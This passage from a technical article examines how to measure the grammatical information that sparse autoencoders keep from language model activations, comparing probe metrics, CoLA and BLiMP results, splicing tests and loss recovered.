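Let S(x) be the score of the probe on the original activations, S(x̂) the score of the probe on the reconstructions, and S₀ the score of a trivial classifier on the same test sentences. The retained share is

R = (S(x̂) − S₀) / (S(x) − S₀)

In the example, the SAE preserves (0.74 − 0.70) / (0.81 − 0.70), or 36%, of the probe's gain in accuracy over accepting every sentence. For balanced accuracy, the figure is (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50), or 40%. Dividing one accuracy by the other overstates how much syntactic information the SAE preserves. It gives 0.74/0.81, or 91%, but a probe that could extract no syntactic information from x̂ would accept every sentence and score 0.70, which still gives 86%. The ratio of F1 scores for the acceptable class is even worse. It is 96% in the example and would be 95% if all the syntactic information were lost.

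The formula needs a clear trivial baseline, and F1 doesn't have one. For F1 on the unacceptable class, always answering "acceptable" scores 0, which would make the retained share 56%. But always answering "unacceptable" scores 0.46, and subtracting that baseline makes the retained share negative, because the probe on x̂ scores only 0.37. Macro F1 has a milder version of the problem. Accepting every sentence scores 0.41, which gives a retained share of 54%, while accepting a random 70% of the sentences scores about 0.50, which gives 39%.

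A classifier that ignores its input scores 0.5 on average in balanced accuracy and 0 in MCC, however often it answers "acceptable". Accuracy also has a clear baseline, which is the score from always giving the majority answer. However, a probe can capture real information and still score below that baseline, as the CoLA model with 65.2% accuracy did.

The retained share is unreliable when the probe on x barely beats the baseline, whichever baseline is used. If that probe had an accuracy of 73% against a baseline of 70%, an error of one percentage point in the accuracy on x̂ would change the retained share by about 33 percentage points.

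### Why a lossy representation pushes a probe towards "acceptable"

In the example, the probe on x̂ accepts 89% of the sentences and the probe on x accepts 75%. A shift like this is expected when a representation loses information. If the vectors contain nothing about acceptability, a logistic regression probe has the lowest training loss when all its weights are zero and its constant is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. It then gives every sentence a 0.7 probability of being acceptable, which is above the cutoff of 0.5, so it accepts them all.

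A partial loss has a similar effect. The probe begins with odds of 7 to 3 that a sentence is acceptable, and it rejects the sentence only if the evidence against it outweighs those odds. To see how quickly rejections disappear, suppose all the evidence is in one number, and that its values form a bell curve for each class. The curves have the same width, and their centres are d standard deviations apart. An SAE that blurred the distinction would reduce d. The best possible probe then performs as follows when 70% of the sentences are acceptable:

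| d | Recall, acceptable | Recall, unacceptable | Balanced accuracy, cutoff 0.5 | Balanced accuracy, cutoff 0.7 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 72% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 91% | 36% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 7% | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Both recalls use a cutoff of 0.5. As the evidence weakens, the probe rejects almost no sentences. At d = 0.5, its F1 for the acceptable class is 0.82, the same as it would get by accepting every sentence.

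Even balanced accuracy is misleading here if the researcher leaves the cutoff at 0.5. An SAE that reduced d from 2 to 0.5 would seem to retain only 8% of the probe's advantage. The retained share is 29% with the cutoff at 0.7, and 33% by AUC, which uses no cutoff. Much of the apparent loss therefore comes from a cutoff that no longer suits the weaker evidence. The 40% retained share in the 700/300 example could be too low for the same reason.

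Researchers can correct for this by weighting the classes or resampling the training data. Class weighting multiplies the training loss on each unacceptable sentence, here by 7/3, so that both classes count equally. If the probe's probabilities are accurate, this has the same effect as raising the cutoff for calling a sentence acceptable from 0.5 to 0.7. Resampling equalizes the classes by either repeating unacceptable sentences or leaving out acceptable ones. Leaving sentences out would remove about four in ten of CoLA's training examples, which is a serious loss for a probe with thousands of weights. Repeating sentences is safe only after the researcher has separated the training and test sets, because otherwise copies of the same sentence can end up in both.

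None of these methods restores information that the SAE has removed. They only keep the probe from defaulting to the majority answer, which would hide the information that remains. They can also lower accuracy. At d = 1, the probe with equal class weights rejects 69% of the unacceptable sentences, compared with 36% without them, but it gets 69% of all sentences right, one point less than a classifier that accepts everything. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a probe trained with balanced classes.

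The researcher can also choose the cutoff directly, by trying several on held-out data and keeping the one with the best score. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) demonstrates the effect on artificial, highly imbalanced data where the highest possible F1 was 67.5%. A class-weighted classifier scored 58.0% with the standard cutoff and 67.5% once its cutoff was tuned. If a researcher tuned the cutoff for x but not for x̂, a gap of that size could appear even if x̂ had lost no information.

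The choice of positive class also matters when a probe is tuned for F1. Lipton and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are accurate, the best cutoff for F1 is half of the best achievable F1. With "acceptable" as the positive class and a best F1 of 0.87, the cutoff is about 0.43, so the probe accepts even more sentences than before. With "unacceptable" as the positive class and a best F1 of 0.65, the probe rejects any sentence with at least a 33% chance of being unacceptable. They also prove that a classifier with no information maximizes expected F1 by calling everything positive. In their case study on labelling medical articles, the tuned classifier would often assign a rare label whose useful features had been lost. Likewise, if an SAE erased all evidence of acceptability, a probe tuned for F1 on the unacceptable class could reject every sentence, and its F1 of 0.46 would look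 like partial preservation.

### The argument over MCC

Chicco and Jurman argue that all scientific fields should prefer MCC to accuracy and F1, mainly because MCC is high only if the classifier does well on both classes. They tested five classifiers on tissue samples from 62 people, 64.5% of whom had colon cancer, an imbalance close to CoLA's. The method with the highest accuracy (0.80) and F1 (0.87) recognized only 52% of the healthy samples, while the method with the highest MCC recognized 69%. A third method had an F1 of 0.75, which Chicco and Jurman say could be mistaken for a good result, but labeling every sample cancerous would have given an F1 of 0.78. The test sets held only about a dozen samples each, so the ranking of the methods is not reliable, but the example shows that the metrics can rank classifiers differently at this level of imbalance.

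The case against accuracy and F1 is strong for data like CoLA. It is less clear that MCC is better than balanced accuracy. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive a formula that connects them. Let q be the share of sentences the probe accepts, and let J be the sum of the two recalls minus 1, a quantity called informedness. J is also twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Then

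MCC = J · √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

So MCC depends on the class shares in the test set and on how often the probe gives each answer. Chicco and colleagues accept that its dependence on class shares makes it unsuitable for comparing results across datasets. In one of their examples, a classifier with 70% recall on both classes gets an MCC of 0.4 on a balanced dataset, while a better classifier, with 80% recall on both, gets only 0.3 on a dataset with 5% positive cases. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024), which is otherwise favourable to MCC, lists the same drawback.

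An SAE experiment that tests both probes on the same sentences avoids this problem because p is fixed, but q still changes. In the 700/300 example, J falls from 0.5 to 0.2, keeping 40% of its value. MCC falls only from 0.53 to 0.29, keeping 55%, because the probe on x̂ gives such uneven answers that the square root rises from 1.06 to 1.46. Opitz criticizes MCC for favouring uneven predictions in this way. This is especially a problem when measuring preservation, since the loss of information makes the predictions uneven.

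Chicco and colleagues also give the best argument for basing the retained share on balanced accuracy. They imagine students who copy some of the correct answers in a yes/no exam and guess the rest. J equals the fraction copied, however many of the correct answers or the guesses are "yes", while MCC can be higher or lower. By J, the probe on x does as well as a student who copied half of the answers, and the probe on x̂ does as well as one who copied a fifth. The retained share for balanced accuracy is the second fraction divided by the first.

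They argue for MCC because balanced accuracy can be high when one kind of answer is almost always wrong. In their example, a dataset has 100,000 positive cases and 10 negative ones. A classifier that gets 90% of each class right has a balanced accuracy of 0.90, but only 9 of its 10,009 negative answers are correct. This matters to a doctor who has to act on a single negative result, but it matters little for CoLA, where a probe with 90% recall on both classes would be right in 79% of its rejections. SAE researchers also don't have to trust individual answers, because they want to know how well a vector separates the classes.

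Opitz's criticism that extra errors can sometimes raise MCC doesn't apply here, because this cannot happen with only two classes. One can check this by differentiating the formula.

Researchers also disagree about AUC. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, argue that MCC should also replace AUC as the standard, while *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* takes the opposite view. A badly placed cutoff cannot affect AUC, which is an advantage when comparing x with x̂. But AUC doesn't show how many sentences a probe would classify correctly, so it can complement but not replace a score based on the confusion matrix.

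Opitz declines to name a best score and recommends reporting several, including the recall for each class when there are few classes. With two classes, this takes only two numbers and resolves most of the disagreement over which score to report. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) notes that the recalls, the class shares and the number of examples are enough to rebuild the whole confusion matrix. Readers can then compute any of the other scores except AUC. MCC is still worth reporting for CoLA because earlier work on the corpus uses it.

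### When accuracy and F1 are enough

Accuracy equals balanced accuracy if the test set has equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Minimal-pair datasets such as BLiMP have this balance by design. Accuracy is also adequate on a mildly imbalanced dataset if the researcher reports the majority baseline and the probe clearly beats it.

F1 can mislead even when the classes are balanced. Chicco and Jurman give an example with 50 cases in each class, where a classifier gets 47 positive and five negative cases right. Its accuracy of 0.52 shows that it is close to guessing, but its F1 is 0.66, and accepting everything would score 0.67. F1 suits tasks where the positive class is rare and correctly ignored cases do not matter, such as finding the few ungrammatical sentences in a long, well-edited text. A researcher who uses it for acceptability probes should make "unacceptable" the positive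 class and report the baseline F1 of 0.46 that comes from rejecting every sentence.

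## What have probes on acceptability data found?

In 2025, one study trained acceptability probes on SAE reconstructions and another trained them on SAE latents. Both used CoLA as one task among several, and neither aimed to measure how much grammatical information an SAE preserves. Their scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well a probe does on the original activations, and the clearest recent figures for that come from a study that didn't use SAEs.

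### What a probe can read from the original activations

Wang and colleagues trained a grammaticality probe on ordinary and artificially damaged sentences, then tested it on CoLA without training it on CoLA's labels. The probe uses only the activation at a sentence's last token, usually a punctuation mark. They fitted one probe per layer and kept the layer with the highest AUC on held-out sentences of the same two kinds. For comparison, they scored each CoLA sentence by its log-probability divided by its length in tokens. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for the AUC on CoLA.

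| Model | Probe | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78–0.80 | 0.67–0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81–0.82 | 0.68–0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79–0.81 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79–0.81 | 0.62–0.65 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.78–0.80 | 0.67–0.69 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74–0.76 | 0.68–0.70 |

Probe scores correlated with sentence probabilities somewhat more closely on CoLA (rank correlations of 0.34 to 0.47) than on BLiMP. Giving the probe the sentence's probability as an extra input did not consistently improve its performance, perhaps because the activations already contain much of that information. A linear regression on the last token's activation explained 51% to 68% of the variance in log-probability per token. When sentences were all grammatical but differed in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", probability distinguished them much better than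 the probe did. This suggests that the probe responds mainly to form.

If a probe's scores form two bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier example, an AUC of 0.80 corresponds to an accuracy of about 77% on CoLA with the best possible cutoff. That is less than seven points above the majority baseline of 70.5%, so a difference of two or three points in CoLA accuracy can represent a large part of what a probe has learned.

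Wang and colleagues also found that the signal is spread widely. They pooled the entries of the activations at all layers and trained probes on small subsets. Probes trained on about ten well-chosen entries worked well on BLiMP, and even those trained on random subsets did better than guessing. Because the grammatical information is so heavily duplicated, an SAE might discard much of it and still leave enough for a probe to find.

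### Accuracy on reconstructions

Researchers usually train SAEs on web text. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that some of this text is foreign to the model, and that an SAE trained on it learns features that reflect the text more than the model. So they had each model generate text for training SAEs, given only the marker that opens a document. They trained top-k SAEs on this text, on FineWeb (filtered web pages) and on The Pile (a large mixed collection), with two random seeds for each setting.

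The SAEs for the six models in the probing experiment had about 12,000 to 18,000 latents, of which 48 or 64 were active at a time. For each sentence, Cho and colleagues averaged the reconstructions over all tokens and trained a logistic regression on the result. They report its accuracy, averaged over the seeds. The CoLA figures are these, in per cent, with the last column comparing the self-trained SAEs to the 70.5% majority baseline:

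| Model | Own text | FineWeb | The Pile | Own text minus 70.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 70.76 | 69.89 | 69.12 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 72.81 | 72.53 | 72.62 | +2.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74.78 | 72.91 | 74.30 | +4.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 69.85 | 63.71 | 67.83 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 74.69 | 74.11 | 74.11 | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.89 | 68.26 | 68.88 | −1.6 |

Cho and colleagues report that the self-trained SAEs score highest for every model. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margin over The Pile is 0.01 points, or a tenth of a sentence in a test set of 1,000. The other margins over the better web-trained SAE range from 0.2 to 2 points, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Still, the ordering is unlikely to be luck alone, because if the three kinds of text were equally good and the six comparisons independent, self-generated text would have a 1 in 729 chance of winning all six. On the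 other two tasks, classifying the sentiment of film and business reviews, the self-trained SAEs won six of the 12 comparisons.

None of this shows that the self-trained SAEs preserve grammar. Eight of the 18 CoLA scores are below the 70.5% baseline, including all three for Pythia 2.8B and all three for Llama 3.2 3B. The paper doesn't state which CoLA sentences were in the test set, so the exact baseline may differ, but it would have to be several points lower to change this result much.

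Despite these low scores, the reconstructions may still contain some information about acceptability. Of the six models, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.2 3B have the longest activations (2,560 and 3,072 entries) and the lowest scores for each kind of training text. Cho and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 training examples per task, but CoLA has only 10,657 sentences. On the much larger set of Yelp reviews, the same two models reached about 94% and 95%. This pattern suggests that the CoLA probes overfitted, learning accidental features of their training sentences. The paper mentions no tuning that would have prevented this.

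Cho and colleagues also planned to test the original activations. Their methods section describes probes on original activations, latents and reconstructions, scored by accuracy and F1 on four datasets. They write that a faithful SAE should lower these scores only minimally. The experiments section lists the same four datasets but only accuracy as a metric. The results omit AG News, the news-topic dataset, and cover only the other three. The appendix gives accuracy on reconstructions, but the paper contains no F1 scores and no scores for latents or original activations.

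The retained share therefore cannot be calculated. For Llama 3.2 1B, the probe on the self-trained SAE's reconstructions scores 4.2 points above the baseline. If a probe on the original activations reached 77%, roughly what Wang and colleagues' AUC implies for this model, the SAE would have kept about 65% of that probe's advantage over the baseline. If a probe trained on CoLA itself reached 80%, the share would be 44%. Both shares depend on guessed probe scores, and Wang and colleagues used a different layer and only the last token.

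The choice of layer, rather than the SAE, may also explain some of the weakness in the CoLA scores. Cho and colleagues placed their SAEs about three quarters of the way through each network, while Wang and colleagues generally found grammaticality easiest to decode from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the SAE is at layer 20 of 26, and the best probe was at layer 8.

Cho and colleagues conclude from the probing results that their self-trained SAEs reflect the model's activations more accurately, with less reconstruction noise. Their other measurements only partly support this. SAEs trained on FineWeb disturbed the models' predictions more than the self-trained ones did, but SAEs trained on The Pile did about as well. The table of training settings also lists no SAEs trained on FineWeb or The Pile for the two Pythia models, although the probing results include both kinds.

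### Latents against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAEs help people build good probes. They collected 113 binary classification datasets, including CoLA. Others cover the sport an athlete plays, the language of a piece of code and whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their experiments use layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and publicly released SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or one million latents.

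They run the model on each text, take the activation at the last token and pass it through the SAE's encoder. They then pick the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differ most between the two classes and train a logistic regression on those alone. The competing methods, which use the original activation, are logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The study doesn't use the decoder, so it tests latents and not reconstructions.

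Kantamneni and colleagues chose a probing method for each dataset as a practitioner might, by taking the one with the highest AUC on validation data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options and compared the test results. With plenty of training data and balanced classes, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also did no better when data was scarce or labels were randomly flipped. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best ordinary one, and when they repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

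For eight datasets, they also tested the probes on a different kind of text from the one used in training. One test replaced CoLA's sentences with a harder set of grammaticality judgments. Overall, across the eight datasets, the SAE probes generalized worse than logistic regression on activations.

These results are consistent with SAEs losing information, but the shortfall could also come from how the latents were selected. A probe on 128 latents ignores all the others, and the selection method evaluates latents one at a time, so it can miss some that are useful only in combination. On nearly all the datasets, AUC kept rising as the probe received more latents. SAEs with more active latents per token also gave better probes, while the total number of latents hardly mattered. An experiment on preservation would have to train the probe on all the latents or on x̂.

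A side experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues comes closest to measuring preservation on CoLA. They trained three classifiers on CoLA's labels: logistic regression on the original activations, a probe on 128 latents, and a classifier that uses a single latent. All three had about the same accuracy when tested against new labels from a panel of language models. This suggests that 128 latents, or even one, hold as much readable information about acceptability as the whole activation. However, we can't calculate the share of information retained, because that requires the majority baseline, and the paper doesn't report what share of sentences the panel accepted.

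The single latent comes from the SAE with a million latents and is active mostly on ungrammatical text. Its AUC against CoLA's labels is 0.76. Wang and colleagues' probe reached about 0.80 on original activations from layer 18 of the same model. Subtracting the chance level of 0.5 from both and dividing gives a retained share of about 87%, which is high for one latent. The true figure is probably lower, because their probe was trained on scrambled sentences and one trained on CoLA should do better. The two studies also used different layers and test sentences. Even so, the latent's AUC is good evidence that this SAE kept some information about acceptability.

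Newer SAE designs have not clearly changed the result for latents. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs on a smaller Gemma model and saw a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar shortfall on artificial activations built from known features. Linear probes detected the features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Noisy labels cannot explain that gap, because the experimenters knew which features were active. The features do not represent grammar, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to CoLA.

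Some later work includes CoLA without reporting a separate score for it. *Shaped SAEs* (2026), which proposes a new family of SAEs, reuses the 113 datasets and reports accuracy averaged over all of them. CoLA contributes less than one per cent of that average, so the average is almost uninformative about acceptability. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses BLiMP instead, and examines the latents active on minimal pairs in GPT-2 and several newer models.

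### The experiment with 19 class ratios

Kantamneni and colleagues also varied the share of positive examples in the training data from 0.05 to 0.95, in 19 equal steps, and gave the test set the same share each time. They scored every probe by AUC. SAE probes did best on validation data more often at the extreme ratios, but adding them to the methods a practitioner could choose from did not meaningfully improve average test performance at any ratio.

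Because AUC doesn't depend on the classification cutoff, this experiment shows how skewed training data affects a probe's ability to rank examples, but not how often an SAE probe defaults to the majority class.

The experiment also does not show whether reconstructions retain information under imbalance. It suggests that imbalance alone is not a good explanation for the poor performance of SAE probes, because they had no advantage at balanced ratios either.

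### Errors in CoLA's labels

The latent that is active on ungrammatical text led Kantamneni and colleagues to question CoLA's labels. They looked at sentences labeled "acceptable" on which the latent was strongly active, and thought most were clearly ungrammatical. The top five include "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco". Ordinary logistic regression on activations found similar cases, such as "Susan hopes herself to sleep", so an SAE was not needed to find them.

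To estimate how common such errors are, they asked three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) to judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences and took the majority vote. The vote differed from the label on 25% of them, nearly twice the 13% that Warstadt and colleagues found with human judges.

The 25% is better read as a disagreement rate than an error rate. Another of the latent's top five sentences is "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did". This ordinary construction moves a verb phrase to the front for emphasis, and the label is right. The sentence about tobacco is fine after "The rules require that", and "I don't remember what all I said" is normal in some American dialects. The panel marked all three as ungrammatical. Linguists choose rare constructions on purpose, and rarity may partly explain both the latent's activations and the panel's judgments.

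Kantamneni and colleagues then tested their classifiers on the sentences where the vote and the label differ. The single latent matched the vote most often, followed by the probe on 128 latents, while logistic regression on activations matched it much less often. They call this remarkable, and it might mean that a latent captures grammaticality itself while an ordinary probe learns the dataset's mistakes.

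Part of the result follows from arithmetic, however. There are only two possible answers, so a classifier that agrees with the vote on these sentences disagrees with the label. Since all the classifiers had about the same accuracy on the full test set, one that does better on the disputed sentences must do worse on the rest. Suppose 250 of 1,000 sentences are disputed. A classifier that agrees with the vote on 75 of these and 675 of the others has an accuracy of 75%, and so does one that agrees on 150 and 600. The second agrees with the vote on twice as many disputed sentences, but it also makes twice as many mistakes where the label and the vote agree. Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments with randomly flipped labels also don't support the idea that bad labels generally affect classifiers trained on latents less.

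Label errors complicate any measurement of preservation on CoLA. The simplest case is a test set in which a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random. If a probe has accuracy A against the correct labels, its accuracy against the given ones is

A′ = e + (1 − 2e) · A

The same formula applies to the classifier that accepts everything, so every probe's advantage over that baseline is multiplied by 1 − 2e, which is 0.74 if 13% of the labels are wrong and 0.5 if 25% are. This factor is the same for the probes on x and x̂, so it cancels out of the retained share. Random errors in the test labels therefore don't bias the share, but they make the estimate noisier because the advantage being measured is smaller.

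Systematic errors in the labels are a bigger problem than random ones. If one of CoLA's sources accepts a construction that most speakers reject, a probe on x may learn to recognize that construction and accept it. If the SAE's reconstruction x̂ lost the information that identifies the construction, the probe's score would fall. This would count as a loss of grammar, even though the probe's new answers were closer to most speakers' judgments. Conversely, the score can stay high, and count as preserved grammar, when x̂ keeps that information only because it also marks a topic or an author's favourite names.

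### Last token or average

The studies also differ in how they turn a sentence into one vector, which makes their figures hard to compare. Wang et al. and Kantamneni et al. use the last token's vector, while Cho et al. average the vectors of all tokens.

In a model that reads from left to right, averaging activations across a sentence dilutes the evidence of a grammatical error. The activations for "The keys to the cabinet" are identical whether the next word is "is" or "are", so only the activations from the verb onwards can reveal the error. An error at the tenth word of a twelve-word sentence affects only three of the twelve activations. The last token's activation can draw on the whole sentence, but it may not retain evidence of the error, since it is mainly used to predict what follows.

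Averaging also affects how damaging an SAE appears. If reconstruction errors were independent from token to token, averaging twelve of them would shrink their typical size by a factor of about 3.5. Errors that point in the same direction on every token would not shrink. A probe on averaged reconstructions may therefore miss damage that matters at individual positions, where the model uses the activations.

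A last-token probe can also mislead by picking up on final punctuation. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often. An acceptability probe could rely on a similar cue if unacceptable sentences in the test set lacked final punctuation more often.

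Kantamneni and colleagues also measured how much pooling across tokens changes the comparison between SAE probes and ordinary ones, using 60 of their datasets, though not CoLA. SAE probes on the last token beat ordinary last-token probes on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6%. The team then let the ordinary probes pool too, by learning which tokens to weight most. When both sides could choose between pooled and last-token probes, the SAE probes won on 8.7%, so most of their apparent advantage had come from allowing pooling only for the SAE probes.

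*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares averaged and last-token latents, on sentiment, topic and emotion. It includes a control that the CoLA experiments lack, a probe trained on 20 randomly chosen active latents. Wang and colleagues found that grammaticality is widely spread, so random latents might do fairly well on CoLA. A probe on selected latents would have to beat them before its score could count as evidence that those latents represent grammar.

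## Does the model still tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when it runs on the reconstruction?

Splicing the reconstruction into the model directly tests whether the model itself still handles grammar, which a probe's score cannot show. The experimenter gives the spliced model the same grammar test as the original. Using minimal pairs also avoids class imbalance.

### Scoring a spliced model on BLiMP

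Take the pair "The keys to the cabinet are old" and "The keys to the cabinet is old". The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the first sentence through the model up to the layer where the SAE sits.
2. At every token, encode the activation x as latents z, decode them into x̂, and put x̂ in place of x.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and note the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it.
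4. Add up these log-probabilities.
5. Do the same for the second sentence and see which total is higher.

The difference between the totals is the preference margin, as *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* calls it. The model gets the pair right if the margin favours the grammatical sentence. With invented log-probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

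| Tokens | Original, "are" | Original, "is" | Spliced, "are" | Spliced, "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | −22.0 | −22.0 | −22.6 | −22.6 |
| are / is | −1.6 | −2.9 | −2.1 | −2.0 |
| old | −6.0 | −6.3 | −6.2 | −6.4 |
| Total | −29.6 | −31.2 | −30.9 | −31.0 |

The first five words cancel out because both sentences begin the same way and the model reads from left to right. The margin falls from 1.6 to 0.1. After "cabinet", the spliced model assigns slightly more probability to "is" than to the correct verb, and the grammatical sentence scores higher overall only because of the word "old". BLiMP counts the pair as correct both times, so an experimenter would miss this damage by reporting only accuracy and not the average margin.

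For this comparison to be fair, the two sentences in each pair need the same number of tokens. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses only such pairs from BLiMP because a difference in length skews the probabilities. Splicing can make the skew worse, because if it slightly lowers the log-probability of most tokens, the longer sentence's total falls more, whether or not that sentence is grammatical.

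If a model's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.78 after splicing (invented figures), it would retain 0.28/0.32, or 87.5%, of its accuracy above chance (0.50). This calculation doesn't work for any set of pairs on which the original model scores below 0.50. Damage that makes the model's choices more random would raise its accuracy on those pairs, so the average over all sets would understate the loss.

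Part of any drop in accuracy could also come from the strangeness of BLiMP's generated sentences, which *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes. Web text contains few sentences like these, so an SAE trained on it may reconstruct them poorly for reasons unrelated to grammar.

### How information can get around an SAE

Some SAEs reconstruct the output of a single attention or feedforward block instead of the whole residual stream. With an SAE on the feedforward block, the vector that later layers receive is

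xᵢˡ⁻¹ + Attnˡ + SAE(FFNˡ)

The first two terms are unchanged. If an attention head in an earlier layer has already copied the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", later layers can read it from xᵢˡ⁻¹, and the model may predict "are" however bad the SAE is.

A high BLiMP score after splicing is therefore weak evidence about such an SAE unless the experimenter also tests the model with the block's output deleted. Suppose accuracy is 0.82 originally, 0.81 after splicing and 0.80 after deletion. The spliced model retains 97% of the original's accuracy above chance, but the SAE preserved only one of the two percentage points that the block contributed.

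An SAE on the residual stream has no such bypass if the experimenter replaces the activations of all tokens at that layer. If the experimenter replaced only the activation at "cabinet", attention heads in later layers could still read the subject's number from the original activation at "keys".

### The missing before-and-after comparison

The most direct evidence would be BLiMP or subject-verb agreement scores for the same model before and after splicing. A brief search found no study that reports them, though such results may exist.

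*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* comes closest to testing this. Its experiments run BLiMP pairs through six models with an SAE spliced in, then run them again with selected latents set to zero. Both runs use the spliced model, so comparing them doesn't measure any damage from the splicing itself. The paper reports BLiMP accuracies of 74% to 80% but doesn't specify whether they come from the original or the spliced models. It gives one figure per model, although the experiments used SAEs at four layers of each, which suggests that the figures are for the original models.

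This would not be difficult to measure. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* makes a similar comparison without SAEs, scaling the output of several attention heads in Pythia 1B and tracking BLiMP accuracy by category. Scaling improved accuracy on subject-verb agreement only for sentence pairs with a distracting phrase or relative clause between subject and verb. An SAE's damage could be just as concentrated, so a study comparing accuracy with and without the reconstruction would need to report each set of pairs separately.

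### Loss recovered

Researchers more often test splicing on ordinary text. They measure the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token, in units called nats. Loss recovered compares the loss after splicing with the loss after deleting the activation, usually by setting it to zero:

loss recovered = (H_deleted − H_spliced) / (H_deleted − H_original)

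With invented losses of 3.0 for the original model, 3.2 after splicing and 11.0 after deletion, it is 7.8/8, or 97.5%.

This score can barely change even when an SAE severely damages grammar. Suppose 2% of tokens depend on agreement and an SAE raises the loss on each of them by one nat. That divides each token's probability by about 2.7. If "are" had a probability of 0.6 and "is" had 0.3, "are" would fall to 0.22, making "is" more likely. The average loss would rise by only 0.02 nats, and loss recovered would fall by 0.02/8, or 0.25 percentage points. A slightly worse reconstruction of names or dates could lower the score by the same amount.

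Gao and colleagues criticize loss recovered because setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Their GPT-4 SAE has a loss recovered of 98.2%, but the spliced model predicts text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Both figures can be true because language models improve slowly with compute. In the invented example, if ten times the compute lowered the loss by 0.2 nats, the spliced model would be no better than one trained with a tenth of the compute, even though its loss recovered is 97.5%.

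That result dates from 2024 and concerns one SAE, so newer SAEs may do better or worse. The compute comparison is easier to interpret than loss recovered, but it still uses loss averaged over all tokens. A spliced model could have the same loss as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, yet be worse at agreement and better at recalling rare facts. Running both models on BLiMP would show whether the SAE damages grammar more than expected from the overall loss.

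Squared reconstruction error is an even less direct measure of grammar than the increase in the model's loss. Gao and colleagues found that the two follow a clean power law for top-k SAEs with a fixed number of active latents. At the same squared error, however, top-k SAEs raise the loss less than other designs do.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested how well such scores predict other qualities of an SAE. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M and scored them on eight metrics, including loss recovered, how well single latents detect known concepts, and how often absorption occurs. The metrics often ranked the SAEs differently. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn coarse and fine features together in a nested code, ranked in the middle on loss recovered at a given sparsity but did best on several other metrics. ReLU SAEs were worst on loss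 recovered, but with more than 200 active latents they were best at detecting concepts with a single latent. Adding latents generally improved loss recovered and made absorption worse.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE. None of their eight metrics tests grammar, so their results don't show how well loss recovered would predict BLiMP accuracy after splicing. Loss recovered might predict BLiMP accuracy better than it predicted their other metrics, because most of those concern individual latents or small groups, while BLiMP would test the whole reconstruction.

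### A splicing test on artificial languages

One published experiment does measure grammatical behaviour after splicing, but in very small models. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained transformers on three artificial languages with exact rules, so whether a string is grammatical is never a matter of judgment:

- Dyck-2 consists of matched brackets of two kinds. "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not.
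- Expr consists of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its one, two or three operands. To check a string, one can count the expressions still needed. The count starts at 1, falls by one with each digit, rises by one with a two-operand operator and by two with a three-operand one, and must reach zero exactly at the end.
- The English-like language combines noun phrases and verb phrases, with ten words for each of six parts of speech. It has no agreement, relative clauses or inflection.

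Each model had two layers and activations with 128 entries. On its own, each generated valid strings over 99% of the time. Menon and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 1,024 latents on the first layer's output, then had the models generate new strings while the second layer ran on the reconstructions. The table gives the percentage of valid strings for SAEs with an L1 penalty and for top-k SAEs. "Normalized" means that the activation was rescaled before or after the SAE processed it.

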